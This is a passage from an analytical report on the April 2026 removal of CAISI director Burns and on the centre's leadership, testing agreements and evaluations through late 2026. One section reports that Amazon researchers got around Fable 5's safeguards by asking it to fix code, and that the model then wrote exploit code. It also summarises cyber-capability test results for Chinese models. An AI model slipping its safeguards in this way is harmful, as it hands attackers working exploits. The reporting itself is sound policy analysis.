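Commerce had an interest in this version, because changing its mind about a candidate who had not yet started is less embarrassing than removing a director in his first week. The Post's sources may also have had interests, which are hard to judge because the sources are anonymous. But many people at the centre could have seen whether a new director turned up on Monday, and a source would have little reason to invent his arrival.

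The two accounts can also be reconciled, because Mitchell did not write that Burns had yet to start work. New federal employees commonly complete forms, training and security checks after their first day, and a full clearance can take months. Burns probably started on Monday and was still in onboarding on Thursday.

The Post attributed the removal to the White House, while Mitchell attributed the choice of Fall to the Commerce Department. Commerce appoints the director, so any replacement would formally be its decision even if the White House had insisted on it. Mitchell's sources may not have known about pressure from the White House, or may have preferred not to mention it.

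### Whether he resigned or was fired

Later accounts differ on whether Burns resigned or was forced out. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counted Fall as the second CAISI director to resign within three months, implying that Burns had also resigned. Stanciuc wrote that Burns was Fall's predecessor and had been pushed out after four days. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Burns was "ousted just four days into his tenure".

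Garance Burke puts it most bluntly in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, writing that the centre's director was "hired and then fired within days". The Post may have used the same word first, since the web address of its article, which Khanna cites in a footnote, includes "fires".

These descriptions are not independent. MeriTalk relied on the Post for its account of Burns, and Khanna cited the Post and the technology magazine PCMag. Burke had spoken to two former government officials about the centre, so she might have had her own information. But her sentence about the firing is background in an article on another subject, and it does not name Burns or give a source.

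The Post still makes the most specific claim, that Burns was asked to resign. None of these accounts quotes Burns or a resignation letter, so it is possible that he refused and the department dismissed him, or that it simply cancelled his appointment. MeriTalk, in counting two resignations, assumes that he did resign.

If he did, "resigned" is formally correct and "fired" is fair in the everyday sense, because there is no sign that he wanted to leave. Both words are also compatible with unfinished onboarding, since a new employee who still has forms to complete can resign or be dismissed.

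The claim that the government never appointed Burns is harder to fit with the rest of the evidence. Officials would have had no reason to ask someone who held no post to resign, although a source might loosely call the withdrawal of a candidate a resignation. Only the Daily Signal's headline implies that he was never appointed. The body of the article is consistent with an appointment that had begun but was not complete. On the available evidence, the government hired Burns, he started work, and it forced him out within the week, probably before he had finished onboarding.

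Burns's exact status should be in the government's files. Federal agencies record appointments and separations on a form called the Notification of Personnel Action, which gives the date an appointment took effect and how it ended. No such form for Burns appears to be public. Khanna asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, the "specific justifications" for the removal, but did not ask for the personnel records.

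## Why Burns was removed: the explanations and the reactions

The Commerce Department is the only part of the government that has commented publicly on the change of director, and it gave no reason. The usual explanation, that the White House objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, comes from two people the Washington Post did not name.

### What the Post's sources claimed

Both people told the Post that officials were concerned about Burns's past work at Anthropic. One added that some senior White House figures had not been briefed on his selection, according to the extracts Slashdot relayed. It is unclear whether the two took part in the conversations they described or only heard about them afterwards, and whether each knew of the concern independently of the other.

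The extracts do not show what kind of concern the sources meant. Officials may have feared that Burns would go easy on Anthropic's models, or that any finding in the company's favour would look biased while government lawyers were fighting it in court. Both are worries about conflicts of interest. Officials may also have disliked giving a senior job to someone from a company that the president had publicly insulted, which is a concern about political loyalty.

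The lack of a briefing probably explains when Burns was removed better than why. Senior officials who hear late about an appointment will normally let it stand unless they dislike it, and then they have to object after the person has accepted the job or even started it. Someone may have reversed the appointment mainly to make a point about who gets to decide, but the source did not claim this.

The White House could plausibly overrule Commerce on such a matter. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, describes how Commerce decided to impose export controls on two Anthropic models in June. The decision was formally the department's, but it came out of a struggle between people with access to the president, in which Lutnick apparently had less influence than several others. Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then pressed Commerce to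 work with Anthropic on restoring access. The people around Trump therefore disagreed about the company, at least by June, but no published account names those who objected to Burns.

### The Commerce Department's statement

The department neither confirmed nor denied to Mitchell that Anthropic was the reason Burns was removed. Mitchell noted that he had come from a company at odds with the administration, but did not write that the department had dropped him because of it.

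The department may simply have found someone better qualified to run an office, a more innocent explanation that fits the praise for Fall's "scientific leadership." Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a research nonprofit, while Burns had no known management record. But Commerce presumably knew about Burns's inexperience when it chose him, so this doesn't explain why it changed its mind in his first week.

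When Fall resigned in July, an official said his appointment was "always intended to be temporary", Stanciuc reported. If that is true, it also counts against this reading, because it suggests that the department cared more about removing Burns than about getting Fall. But the official had an obvious reason to play down a resignation after three months, and the April statement did not describe Fall's appointment as temporary.

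### How the Anthropic explanation became a fact

MeriTalk, writing about a week after the removal, attributed to the Post the claim that Burns lost the job after the White House "realized he had previously worked for Anthropic". The Post's source, as Slashdot relayed the report, said only that some senior figures had not heard about the selection in advance. Those people may well have learned about his work at Anthropic only after Commerce had chosen him, so "realized" could be accurate for them. It is misleading for the government as a whole, because Commerce almost certainly knew about it.

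By July, coverage often gave this explanation without attributing it to the Post. Stanciuc wrote, without citing a source, that Burns "was pushed out after four days over his ties to Anthropic", and acknowledged in the next sentence that nobody had explained the departure publicly in any detail. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gave the same motive in nearly the same words, also without a source. The article counts three AI testing chiefs lost in about a year but names only Burns and Fall.

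Other writers stated the claim less confidently but changed its content. Transformer wrote that the removal was "attributed in part" to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, without saying who attributed it or what the other part was. In August Khanna wrote that "many believe" the administration's hostility toward Anthropic was behind it. Antipathy and hostility are stronger than the "concern" in the Post's report, which could have been a worry about impartiality. Khanna's letter is also unreliable on details, since he writes in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him.

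None of these accounts added a new source for the motive. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November gave no reason for the April firing. Although outlets have repeated the Anthropic explanation since 24 April, the evidence for it is therefore about as strong as it was then.

The reported explanation is still probably correct. Two people gave it to a newspaper that had the basic events right, it fits the relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and no one has offered a better account of why the department would drop a director it had just hired. Neither Commerce nor the White House appears to have denied it. It is unclear whether officials were worried about bias or were punishing an association.

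### Dean Ball's criticism, and who kept quiet

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". He wrote that Burns, after giving up Anthropic stock and moving across the country, had been "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face".

Ball also wrote that "obviously" Burns had lost the job because of his association with Anthropic. He seems to have inferred the motive from the circumstances, and he did not claim to have heard it from an official. His comments are better evidence of how the decision looked to someone who had worked in this administration than of how officials made it.

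Dean Ball had no evident reason to take Anthropic's side. He later joined OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, and in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he cited Anthropic's restrictions on one of its models as an example of anti-competitive conduct presented as safety.

Neither Burns nor Anthropic appears to have commented publicly. Anthropic had reason to stay silent, since it was in court with the government while trying to repair relations with the White House. A complaint on Burns's behalf would also have strengthened the impression that he was loyal to the company. Burns may have wanted to work with the government again, or just to be left alone.

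The White House has not given a public explanation either. In November it did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and instead sent a general statement about Trump's AI initiatives.

In Congress, Khanna's letter is the most direct challenge, although most of it is about Chinese models and the centre's decision to stop publishing some of its findings on them. No reply from Lutnick appears to be public. Republicans who support the centre have focused on its work and legal status. Representative Jay Obernolte of California wants to make it permanent by law. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina argued at the end of a June letter, copied to Lutnick and Wiles, that more research from the centre's "informed experts" would help American developers (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*).

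### The case for removing him

One can reasonably argue that Burns should not have had the job, whatever officials thought of Anthropic. He had worked for the company until shortly before he became CAISI's director, a job that includes overseeing tests of its models. Anthropic was also suing the government, and the director might hear what Pentagon officials privately thought about its products through the centre's task force on national security testing.

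Burns's findings would have been open to suspicion whether or not they favoured Anthropic. If CAISI had reported that Mythos was safe enough for wider release, the Pentagon could have dismissed the result as a favour to his old colleagues. A harsh report might have looked like an attempt to prove his independence. Rival labs would have worried too, because they give the centre confidential access to unreleased models and Burns might later have returned to Anthropic. No lab is known to have complained.

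Federal ethics rules cover some of this. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their own financial interests (Office of Government Ethics, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, 1994). For example, a CAISI finding that Mythos was dangerous could have delayed sales and lowered the value of any Anthropic shares Burns still held.

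The ban covers matters in which an employee's spouse, minor child, business partner or prospective employer has a financial interest, as well as those affecting the employee's own shares, according to PolicyRisk's *§208 Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2026). Under one of the limited exceptions, the official who appointed the employee can approve participation in writing beforehand if the employee has fully disclosed the interest and the official decides that it is too small to affect the employee's judgment.

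A separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers impartiality and applies even when no money is at stake. For a year after leaving an employer, an official should stay out of any particular matter in which that employer is a party, or represents one, if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. The agency can still authorise the official to take part if it decides the government's need for them outweighs that doubt.

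Under this rule, Burns would probably have had to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models, and out of agreements with the company, until about April 2027. He could mostly still have worked on general guidelines and standards, since the rule is about matters that involve specific parties. It would not normally have covered OpenAI, because he had moved to Anthropic by December 2024 and the one-year period had already ended.

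Burns would have had to get rid of all his shares to solve the financial problem. Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable stock, which could mean that he sold shares he owned or forfeited shares he would have received by staying. People who leave a company often forfeit future shares but keep those they already own, so it is unclear whether Burns still had any. Selling everything would also not have resolved the impartiality problem, because that rule concerns the former job itself.

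Recusal, or formally stepping aside from a matter, would have dealt with most of what the impartiality rule covers. A deputy could have supervised the work on Anthropic and reported on it to NIST's leadership. But this would have been awkward in April 2026, when Mythos was the model the centre most urgently needed to understand. Burns would have spent his first year unable to work on it or on anything else involving Anthropic, one of the few leading American developers.

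Neither step would have satisfied officials who objected to what they thought Burns believed or to having a former Anthropic employee in a visible post. The steps would not have fully reassured competitors either. Rules on confidential information would have applied to Burns after he left government, but competitors would still have had to trust him to obey them.

Even so, both rules provide for hiring people with recent ties to industry and limit only what they may work on. The conflict was also foreseeable, because the lawsuits, his last employer and the centre's testing role were all public before he started. That makes it a better reason not to choose Burns than to remove him after four days. Officials who had not heard about the choice could reply that this was their first chance to object.

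No official appears to have publicly cited conflicts of interest as a reason for removing Burns. That explanation is more respectable than political hostility, and the department could have given it without criticising Burns. It didn't, which is weak evidence that conflicts of interest were not the main concern, although departments often refuse to discuss personnel decisions whatever the reason.

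### Whether it will put experts off government work

Ball's phrase "own goal" implies that the removal will harm the government, and the most obvious harm is to recruitment. A researcher who leaves a leading lab for CAISI gives up a much larger income, often including stock, and may have to move to Washington. After Burns's removal, a sensible candidate would also consider that the job could disappear within a week for a reason they had disclosed from the start.

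The effect should be strongest for people at Anthropic. It may also extend to other labs, because employees of a company on good terms with the White House cannot be sure the relationship will last. Anthropic had been a Pentagon contractor only a few months earlier. People who already work in government or at research nonprofits have less reason to worry, and Fall, who had done both, took the job at once.

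There is little evidence that Burns's removal has deterred anyone from working at the centre. Nimitz Tech wrote that the episode reflected "broader challenges in recruiting technical talent" but gave no figures and quoted no one. Nobody seems to have said publicly that they turned down a job there because of it, and there are no published numbers on applications before and after April.

The centre has had other problems that would put people off working there. In 2025 Lawfare warned that planned dismissals at NIST endangered a federal hiring drive that had brought in 250 AI specialists by October 2024. The plans targeted employees on probation, who are mostly recent hires and are easier to dismiss. Anyone arriving from a lab would be just as easy to dismiss at first. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had "experienced departures", but not how many people had left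 or why.

Some evidence goes against the gloomiest predictions. In July, three months after the removal, Transformer reported that the centre was still thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and that Paul Christiano remained head of AI safety. However, existing staff may stay for reasons that would not persuade a newcomer to join, such as loyalty to colleagues or work they have already started.

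Transformer also argued that a law making the centre permanent would give it stability and might help it attract talent. This is plausible for ordinary staff, who would worry less about the centre closing. Such a law would have done little for Burns unless it also limited the government's power to remove the director, because he lost his job in April while the centre stayed open.

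## Chris Fall's appointment and the centre's leadership since, April to December 2026

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, ran CAISI for about three months and resigned on 20 July 2026. The director of NIST has been its acting head since then. By early December the Commerce Department did not appear to have named a permanent director.

### Fall's background and appointment

Fall had spent most of his career managing government science. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, traces that career back to 2012, when he ran the Office of Naval Research's international liaison office. He was the agency's acting chief scientist in 2017 and 2018, and he also led work on national security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. From 2018 to 2021 he was at the Energy Department, first as acting head of its advanced energy research agency and then as director of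 the Office of Science. He later worked at MITRE as vice president for applied sciences, staying nearly four years, according to his LinkedIn profile.

Fall therefore had the management and government experience that Burns lacked. None of Fall's known posts was mainly about AI, whereas Burns had worked for about seven years on measuring and training the kind of model the centre tests. Because Paul Christiano was still in charge of the technical side, the centre arguably needed a manager more than it needed another researcher.

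MeriTalk gave MITRE as Fall's most recent employer before his appointment, but Bennet wrote that he had since become senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. If Bennet is right, the department replaced Burns with someone who already worked for its second-ranking official. Fall could have agreed to take the job within hours, so having a replacement ready on 23 April is only weak evidence that Commerce had been planning the change for days.

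The dates given for Fall's appointment also vary by about a week. Commerce told Mitchell on 23 April that Fall was the "next Director", and NIST confirmed his role to MeriTalk around 1 May. In July MeriTalk wrote that Fall had joined the centre a week after the Washington Post's report on Burns. MeriTalk probably mistook the date of NIST's confirmation for his start date. His first day is not public.

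### New agreements and a dispute over who tests models

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted Fall saying that the agreements would help the centre expand its work "at a critical moment". A spokesperson added that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated and were still in force. Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, had left the post of director less than two weeks earlier.

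The announcement soon disappeared from the department's website. On Monday 11 May the link led to an error message and later to the centre's home page, according to a Reuters story in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Lawfare dated the removal to the previous Friday and cited the Post, which attributed it to "sensitivity" at the White House. The Post's sources also described a conflict between Commerce and the national security agencies over testing.

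The agreements themselves seem to have survived. In July Quartz still listed all three companies among those whose unreleased models the centre tested.

Both sides had a reasonable claim to the work. The intelligence agencies know more about cyberattacks and can use secret information to design tests. The centre had been testing models for longer, and companies were used to dealing with it.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that favoured the security agencies. It required the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to Budd, the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Companies could volunteer their models for government review up to 30 days before a wider release.

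A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. People who spoke to the Journal said some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The centre was still expected to test models and share its results inside the government.

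### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending software.

Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send or disclose to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter containing the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

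Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Lutnick had called Amodei that day, on Trump's instructions, to warn him. Amodei called back in the evening after realising he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The government acted because of a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a business partner. Amazon's researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found several weaknesses and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

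Anthropic called this a minor finding. It wrote that older and weaker models, both its own and other companies', could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. This is a fairly strong objection to withdrawing the models, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same thing with a competitor's product. The government may have had other evidence, since a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it has not published them.

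In the following weeks, Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick dealt with the matter at a G7 summit, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Fall was one of several officials with a say. Cairncross was also holding technical meetings, and he was quarrelling with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over how involved the Treasury should be.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and argued that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, according to the official cited by Axios, and the company had to make more. Its main fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June, Anthropic (2026) claimed that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more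 often during ordinary programming.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes. Both could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still failed against Amazon's technique. CAISI does not appear to have published its results, so its view is known only through the company it was testing and an anonymous official.

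The episode gave the centre a stronger role than its voluntary agreements had. It still could not block a release itself, but its judgment helped determine when Commerce would lift an order that had taken two models off the market.

### The centre's published evaluations

Despite the pause in public reports, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, while Fall was still director. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025, putting it roughly six months behind. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks was similar to that of an Anthropic model from February 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help write working attacks on software, although it seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese models that anyone can download.

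Six days later the centre and its British counterpart published a joint report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. However, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

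In another test, the models had to break into a simulated company network through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached between 28 and 29 steps on average. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the network had no active defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

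Both reports are about Chinese models and mention American ones only for comparison. The most likely explanation is that the pause applied mainly to American companies' models, though no official has publicly confirmed this. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking that the centre be free to publish as much as possible. The report on GLM-5.2 came out three weeks later, but there is no evidence that his letter affected its publication.

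Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In August Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the centre to study the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials considerable discretion. The main findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship.

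The centre updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August and does not appear to have published another model assessment since. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

### Fall's resignation

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning. It gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment. Fall does not seem to have explained his decision publicly either.

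A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was "always intended to be temporary". The April announcement does not support this, since Commerce called him the "next Director", not the acting or interim director. NIST's confirmation didn't mention a time limit either, and in May he was speaking publicly as the centre's director.

Some circumstances fit the official's remark. When Fall took over, NIST itself had no permanent director. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, won Senate confirmation on 18 May and took the oath on 30 June (NIST 2026). Fall left less than three weeks later. Commerce may have wanted an experienced person to run the centre until Raman could choose a director, and a senior adviser already in the department would have been a convenient choice.

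The same official said Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. If so, he must have started at about the time he took office, and the department knew before 20 July that it would need a new director. This suggests that Fall's departure was less sudden than it looked from outside, but it doesn't show that anyone had planned it in April. Fall could have said in June that he wanted to leave, or his superiors could have lost confidence in him that month.

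If the department had always intended to replace Fall, it was also oddly slow to find a successor. The remark may accurately describe a private understanding, but the public record from April contradicts it, and nobody has produced a document from the time that supports it.

### Raman as acting director, and the change of name

Raman became acting director of CAISI in addition to running NIST, which also works on quantum technology, manufacturing and biotechnology, so he cannot give the centre his full attention. In July the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks", but more than four months later it did not appear to have done so.

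On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". By early November CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

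Two former government officials told the Associated Press that an office of the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. Critics in the story, which ABC News carried on 8 November, worried that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

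Both are possible, but the arrangement is risky for an office whose value depends on companies and the public trusting its results. An informal reporting line is also harder to examine than a formal one because it may leave no written record of who asked for what.

The White House was reorganising its AI work at about the same time. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In late November Clayton was also due to take temporary charge of the national cyber director's office, which Cairncross had led in June. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would stay there while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation. The centre's next director will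 probably have to deal with Clayton.

### Money and a possible law

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This is very little for an office that must compete with AI companies for staff and pay for the computing power to test the largest models. In June Anthropic offered to lend staff to government testers and provide a "significant" amount of computing power. The offer is useful, but it would also make the testers more dependent on a company whose products they must judge.

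In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would establish the centre in law and authorise a budget of $100 million a year. The centre would also license independent auditors, and developers of frontier models would have to hire one to check whether their precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. OpenAI separately proposed that the centre carry out mandatory evaluations of the most capable models but have no power to approve or block those models.

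Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft but doubted that it would pass. The main dispute was over a clause that would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, and several AI safety groups also opposed it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### What can be traced to Burns's removal

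Fall's appointment was a direct result of Burns's removal. It is less clear whether the removal also contributed to the vacancy since July, which began when Fall resigned, because nobody has publicly linked that resignation to Burns. Candidates might be wary of a job that two people left within three months, which may have slowed the search for a successor, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

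Most of the centre's other troubles have a better explanation than Burns's departure, and he would have faced them too had he stayed. The pause in its reports came with the June order on testing, the September order gave it its new name, and no published account connects its small budget with Burns.

Burns might have been in a weaker position than Fall in June. Ethics rules would probably have kept Burns out of the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which became the centre's most important work that year. Fall had no known tie to Anthropic and could represent the centre in person.

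More plausibly, Burns's removal and some of the later problems had a common cause. Some senior White House figures had reportedly not heard about his selection in advance, and about two weeks after he left, the Commerce Department's announcement of the new testing agreements disappeared because of White House "sensitivity". In both cases the department seems to have acted on AI testing without enough White House support, and then had to back down.

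The removal also did not lead to a general break with Anthropic. On 30 June the company wrote that it had worked closely with the government for the past ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, which means the work began around 21 April, Burns's second day at the centre. Officials apparently started working with Anthropic on the approach in the same week that they decided a former Anthropic employee could not run the office that tested its models.

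No public information appears to exist about what Burns has done since April, including whether he has returned to Anthropic, joined another lab or gone back to academic research.
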